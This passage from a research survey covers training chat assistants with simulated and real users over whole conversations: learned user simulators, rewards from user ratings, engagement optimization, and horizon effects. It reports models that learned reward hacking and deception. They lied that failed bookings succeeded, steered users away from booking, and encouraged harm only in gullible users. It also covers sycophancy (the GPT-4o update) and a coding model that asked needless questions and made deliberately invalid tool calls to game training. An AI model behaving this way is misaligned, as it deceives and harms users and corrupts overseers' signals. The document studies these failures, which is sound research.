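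The human study also gives a reason to distrust small gaps in these scores. When tested with the learned simulator, the assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, yet people had no preference between them. They might not notice a 2-point gap between single-turn and multi-turn training either. By the same scores, single-turn training achieved 91% to 96% of the improvement from training with the learned simulator. The user study did not include the single-turn assistant, so people never compared these two methods.

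The difference between the assistants might be larger in longer conversations. When the learned simulator played the user, the assistant trained with it beat the one trained with the seeded role-player by more as conversations got longer. Its lead stayed about the same when the seeded role-player was the user. In the human study, the assistant trained with the learned simulator also tended to win more often at later turns, but the intervals for individual turns were wide. All of these conversations were short, and the researchers did not report the same turn-by-turn comparison for single-turn training.

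Training on simulated conversations took a lot of compute even for a 3-billion-parameter assistant, with each run using about 600 GPU-hours and roughly 100,000 conversations. Four of the eight GPUs ran the judges, two ran the simulated user and two trained the assistant. The simulator can also become less reliable during training, because the assistant's replies become less like those in the logs the simulator learned from. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns, but a short simulation may end before the benefit of an early question appears.

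### A simulated user that supplies the reward

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026) has the simulated user grade the assistant, so training needs no separate judge. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 base models on about 130,000 WildChat conversations. Before each message, the simulator writes a private evaluation of the assistant's last reply. The evaluation records the user's thoughts, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the reply followed the request, whether the user's reaction is critical, and a few words of feedback.

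Real users left no such notes, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them from the logs, and the ratings the simulator learned from are Gemini's guesses about what users thought. In a separate set of 909 conversations that people themselves had rated, the 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.38, compared with 0.24 for a model of the same size that was only prompted.

The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant with GRPO, using the average rating across turns as the reward. The table gives results on WildBench. Compute is the estimated number of arithmetic operations in training, in units of $10^{19}$.

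| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% | 5.3 |
| Prompted | Its own ratings | 40.5% | 2.1 |
| Learned, without evaluations | Separate judge | 40.6% | 5.3 |
| Learned, with evaluations | Separate judge | 41.1% | 5.5 |
| Learned, with evaluations | Its own ratings | 41.4% | 2.5 |

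Removing the judge cut compute by more than half without lowering the score. The choice of simulator mattered much less than in the earlier experiment. With a separate judge, the learned simulator without evaluations beat the prompted one by 0.8 points, whereas Suh and colleagues found a gap of 5.1 points for an assistant of the same size when both simulated users started from real first messages. Their simulators were larger and different models judged WildBench, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable. Still, the benefit of a learned simulator may vary a lot between set-ups. The new experiment tested the assistants only on WildBench, not in conversations with people.

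### Agents that work with a user

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, studied agents whose tasks depend on what a user tells them. They built eight environments, with tasks such as guessing what the user is thinking of, uncovering a story's hidden twist or booking a trip that fits unstated preferences. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on five of the environments, with Qwen3-32B simulating the user, and tested them on all eight with GPT-4o simulating the user.

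The main experiment compared two ways to score a conversation for GRPO: adding up the rewards from every turn, or discounting later rewards. Discounting raised the larger model's average score from 0.508 to 0.565 and the smaller one's from 0.466 to 0.527. It may help because it ranks eight successful conversations by how quickly they succeed, even when their undiscounted totals are the same.

Giving turns unequal credit lowered the scores by 0.01 to 0.04 compared with equal credit. The researchers explain that their rules did not distinguish useful questions from useless ones when neither earned an immediate reward.

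Reinforcement learning worked better after supervised training on conversations in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the user. Without that supervised training, performance levelled off early. Training with GPT-4o as the user also generally gave better results than training with Qwen3-32B. However, GPT-4o also played the user in the tests, so the agents may simply have adapted to it.

Qian and colleagues then replaced the test user with real people in two guessing games. The smaller model guessed correctly in 78% of games with people, compared with 61% when GPT-4o played the user, and the larger model's rate rose from 56% to 78%. GPT-4o mostly gave brief answers such as "yes" or "no", while people treated the game as a joint effort and offered hints. The researchers reported no results for untrained models with people, so the test shows only that people were easier partners in these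 games. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, people were harder partners than most simulators.

### MIMESIS

*MIMESIS* uses the same eight environments to test a learned simulator as a training partner. Its 9-billion-parameter simulator first learned to write private reasoning before each message, then was trained with reinforcement learning on a mixture of simulation tasks. In one task, it plays a customer with one of 13 target behaviors and talks to a fixed support agent. Its reward is higher if the behavior appears at a suitable moment, sounds natural and fits the facts of the case, and lower if it describes the behavior instead of acting it out.

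The researchers froze the MIMESIS simulator and trained agents against it with GRPO. They then tested these agents, and others trained against GPT-5.5, with nine simulated users that neither group had trained with. Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5, and scored higher with all nine.

The simulator's private reasoning can also help to train the agent. After a conversation, a coaching model reads what the simulated user thought of a reply and what it said next, and writes a short note on how to improve the reply. A copy of the agent then calculates how probable each token of that reply would have been if the agent had seen the note. If $\Delta$ is the change in the token's log-probability, the training loss gains the term

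$$-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\,\log\pi_\theta(\text{token}),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the note counts. With $\beta=1$, a token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a weight of 0.67, and one that falls from 0.2 to 0.1 gets 0.33. The extra term therefore favors the parts of the reply that agree with the note, but it never directly lowers the probability of a bad one. Adding it raised the average score to 31.1. The finished agent never sees the notes or the simulator's thoughts.

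Doing well with nine unfamiliar simulated users is better evidence that the agents would serve real people well than doing so with the one used in training. But all nine were language models, and no people tested the agents, so the gains of 3.4 and 1.6 points may not carry over to real users.

### A test in a live product

Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health support chatbot Ash, has tested simulator-based training on its own users. It fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate them, using up to 160,000 real sessions. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) then refined this simulator in rounds. In each round, a classifier learned to tell simulated sessions from real ones, and DPO trained the simulator to avoid messages that revealed it as a simulator. After two rounds, 14 chatbots' error rates with the simulator had a correlation of 0.82 with their error rates with real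 users.

The company also used the simulator to generate examples of mistakes and trained three chatbots on them with DPO, hoping to make such mistakes rarer. It then ran an A/B test, giving some users the old version and others the new one. The table gives the percentage of chatbot messages in which GPT-5 found a problem.

| Chatbot based on | Real users, old version | Real users, new version | Simulated users, old version | Simulated users, new version |
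|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.71% | 3.56% | 2.65% | 3.25% |
| Llama | 2.32% | 2.64% | 2.42% | 2.87% |
| GPT | 1.54% | 1.42% | 1.78% | 2.13% |

The training did not significantly reduce problems with real users. Problems became significantly more common in the Qwen-based chatbot, and the changes in the other two were small enough to be chance. In the same comparison with simulated users, the problem rate rose significantly for all three chatbots. The researchers describe the direction of change as consistent between real and simulated users, although the GPT-based chatbot's rate fell slightly with real users. Testing only with simulated users would have given a correct warning about the Qwen-based chatbot and possibly a false one about the GPT-based chatbot.

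The rates are also rough, because a human annotator who reviewed 100 sessions agreed with only 45% of the problems GPT-5 flagged. The A/B test had no version trained on mistakes from real conversations, so it can't show whether the simulated data or the DPO training was at fault.

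## What goes wrong when training rewards the user's reaction?

Training on real users' reactions avoids the errors of a simulated user, but people can approve of an assistant that has misled them. In single-turn training, a model can exploit this only through the wording of one reply. When the score covers a whole conversation, a reply can also change what the user asks for next, how they feel, and whether they discover a mistake.

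The policy gradient treats all of a reply's effects on the user alike, because the Q-function averages over everything the user might do next. Suppose a flight booking fails, and the user rates the conversation at the end. The assistant could admit the failure and get a lower rating, or claim that the booking worked. It could also spend a turn making the user doubt the trip, so that they no longer want the booking and have no reason to complain. Training would credit that turn for the good rating, just as it would credit a useful clarifying question.

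### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with fictional friends, mentors and other characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a small reward model on the behavior of the app's users. From the conversation so far, the model learned to predict whether the user would keep talking after a reply, whether they would ask for a different one, and, using ratings for a small share of replies, how many stars they would give it. The chatbot, based on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, then wrote four candidate replies at each turn, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted score. The chatbot's weights didn't change, so this was selection by a reward model and not reinforcement learning.

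In live tests, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. The researchers also followed groups of new users for 30 days. The table gives changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
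| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues wanted chatbots to be entertaining and engaging. The training signal that lengthened conversations most improved user retention least, so conversation length was a poor guide even to the company's own goal. The study did not measure whether the longer conversations benefited users.

### Manipulating only the users who fall for it

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what a model learns when some users reward bad behavior. The researchers started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already received safety training, and put it in four settings: therapy, booking travel or events, advice on risky choices, and political questions. Conversations had one or two assistant replies. A language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each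 round, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations good and the worst-rated sixteenth bad, then trained on both with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which learns from single outputs labelled good or bad instead of from pairs.

Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging theft and drug use by users who wanted permission, and agreeing with extreme political views. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded or suggest that the user might not want to go. Harmful behavior also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

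The researchers then made only some of the therapy users gullible and included notes on each user's character in the model's input. Even when just 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving the others sound advice. Rarity offers so little protection because the model can tell the two groups apart. Suppose gullible users rate harmful encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while other users rate them 2 and 8. A model that can't distinguish the groups gets higher ratings by encouraging harm only if more than 60% of users are gullible, but one that can gains 4 points each time it encourages harm in a gullible user, however few there are.

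The model could identify gullible users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. When the only difference was that gullible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to tell them apart by color preference. In another test, half the users were gullible and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with others. A model can therefore use the early turns of a conversation to find out who is susceptible before it decides how to behave.

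The attempted remedies had mixed results:

- **Adding safety data.** Harmful behavior fell only slightly, even when ordinary safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.
- **Filtering conversations with a judge.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it found harmful before each training round. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

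Standard tests also missed most of the problem. Training often left scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks unchanged, and when 2% of users were gullible, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores without removing the harmful behavior in therapy conversations.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic. In the advice setting, for example, users who chose the harmful option had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The experiments show that this kind of targeting can emerge from simple training on approval, but they don't show how often it would happen with real users.

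### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them into impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including new ways of using memory and fresher data. Another change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment. It did not report training versions without each change, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

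The episode involved feedback on replies, not conversation-level reinforcement learning, so it is evidence about what users' approval rewards but not about passing credit back to earlier turns.

User approval also misled the release decision. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because offline evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. The trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training, so it was unlikely to catch a model that had learned to please people too much.

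Rewarding users' approval can reinforce problems other than flattery. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations on Claude.ai that could disempower users in ways they might regret. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this got thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline. A reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies didn't reliably penalize such behavior in synthetic tests, so combining one with users' ratings may not be enough to prevent this.

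Supervised fine-tuning can also make models sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage in three families of open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. Supervised fine-tuning generally caused the largest increase, while preference training added little or nothing. On a test of whether models give up correct answers, preference training lowered the rate at which they did so in two families and raised it by 3.3 points in the third. These results don't measure what happens when models are trained on users' own ratings.

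*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found a larger effect. DPO and six related methods made models more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user pushed back in the next message. The DPO training data contained no overt examples of this, and only 4% of it was multi-turn. The researchers trace the behavior to the model that wrote the preferred replies, whose habits carried over to the trained models. Removing sycophantic conversations from the data would therefore not have prevented it.

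### Flattery that builds over turns

Small agreements can add up over a conversation because users may treat each one as new evidence that they are right, much as the telephone system's confidence in "Thai" rose each time it recognized the word. But if the assistant would have agreed whether or not they were right, its agreement is not evidence.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated this process in 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. The simulated user updated its beliefs rationally but didn't know that the chatbot was sycophantic. The more sycophantic the chatbot was, the more often the user became convinced of something false. This is a mathematical model with no people or language models, so it shows that rational updating doesn't prevent such spirals, but not how common they are.

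Evidence from real conversations suggests that users and models can make each other more sycophantic. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that when people talked to models, sycophancy from either side predicted more from the other at the next turn. With simulated users, the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so. The simulated users were also more sycophantic than the models, whereas the real users were less so. An assistant trained with such simulators would therefore be trained on a different feedback loop from the one it has with real users.

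Testing with several simulators might not reveal this. *FIGS* (2026) ran three assistants against three simulators of different strengths, on 100 scenarios each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed the sycophancy test in 38% to 42% of conversations, GLM 5.3 in 57% to 64%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 67% to 72%. The choice of simulator made little difference, but all three simulators were language models and could be unrealistic in the same ways.

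### Questions that game the reward

Models can also learn to exploit the reward by asking clarifying questions, which much multi-turn work tries to encourage. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* trained models to imitate human speakers, but the models raised their scores from a small Qwen judge by asking needless questions, reaffirming details of the conversation and repeating recent turns word for word. Filters stopped some of the simpler tricks, but adding a reward based on length introduced new ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to exploit as a judge but too expensive to use in training.

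The same thing happened with real users at Cursor, which makes a code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training the company's coding model, Composer, on how users respond, with a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, but it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. This would have sharply reduced how much it edited, so the team changed the reward. Composer had also learned to make deliberately invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because training discarded examples with invalid calls.

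Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, since people who need working code notice when they don't get it. In an A/B test, a version trained this way received 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and 2.3% more of its edits stayed in the code. The argument is weaker for personal advice, where the user may never find out that the assistant was wrong.

### Would a longer horizon make flattery less attractive?

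Training on more of the conversation should discourage bad advice if that advice eventually annoys the user. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.9 but leads to trouble, so the next turn scores 0.2, while an honest reply scores 0.6 and then 0.7. Training on the first turn alone favors the flattering reply, but training on the sum of both turns favors the honest one, 1.3 to 1.1.

A longer horizon gives a model more time to benefit from influencing the user. If making the user dependent lowers the reward by 0.3 now and raises it by 0.1 on every later turn, it increases the total only when more than three turns follow. Some kinds of influence are also impossible without several turns. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) proves that, in a simple class of problems, if users give higher average rewards after a lasting change in what they value, every optimal policy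 will bring about that change once the horizon is long enough. A longer horizon can also discourage influence. The paper's example is clickbait, which attracts people now but loses their trust later. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

The case for longer horizons therefore depends on whether the cost ever shows up in the reward. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this by delaying the rating instead of lengthening the conversation. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after talking to the assistant, $s$ the facts that matter to the decision, and $U(s,z)$ the value of what the user then does. An immediate rating reflects what the user expects,

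$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big],$$

where the belief $b$ depends on what the assistant told them. Their method replaces $b$ with a simulation of the outcome that doesn't depend on the assistant's words. An assistant can then no longer earn a better rating by making a bad purchase sound good.

Researchers trained Llama 3 8B with DPO to advise shoppers, using another language model as the customer and rater. One version learned from ratings given before the outcome was known, and the other from ratings given afterwards. Then 200 people each used one of the two versions to shop for a product that met a set requirement. True utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

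| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers were equally satisfied with both assistants until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that delayed feedback can reduce misleading advice, at least when the outcome is easy to check. But the assistants' answers were written in advance, the conversations had at most two rounds, and no real money was at stake. The experiment did not use reinforcement learning over long conversations.

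Williams and colleagues tried training with horizons of up to ten steps. Training was unstable, and harmful behavior was not significantly more common than with one or two steps. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. The result doesn't show that longer horizons are safer, and none of these studies compares flattery towards real users after short- and long-horizon training.

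Many harms also appear only after the conversation has ended. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest. Each comforting answer may be reasonable, but over several weeks the answers can delay an honest assessment. They propose an optional mode that asks follow-up questions days or weeks later and learns from outcomes such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. They have not trained such a model, and they acknowledge that these outcomes are sparse and noisy, that collecting them raises privacy concerns, and that the approach could become paternalistic.

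Retention is much easier to measure than long-term benefit to users, but it is a poor substitute. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models made people more dependent on them. A reward based on whether users return a month later could therefore favor flattery despite its long horizon.
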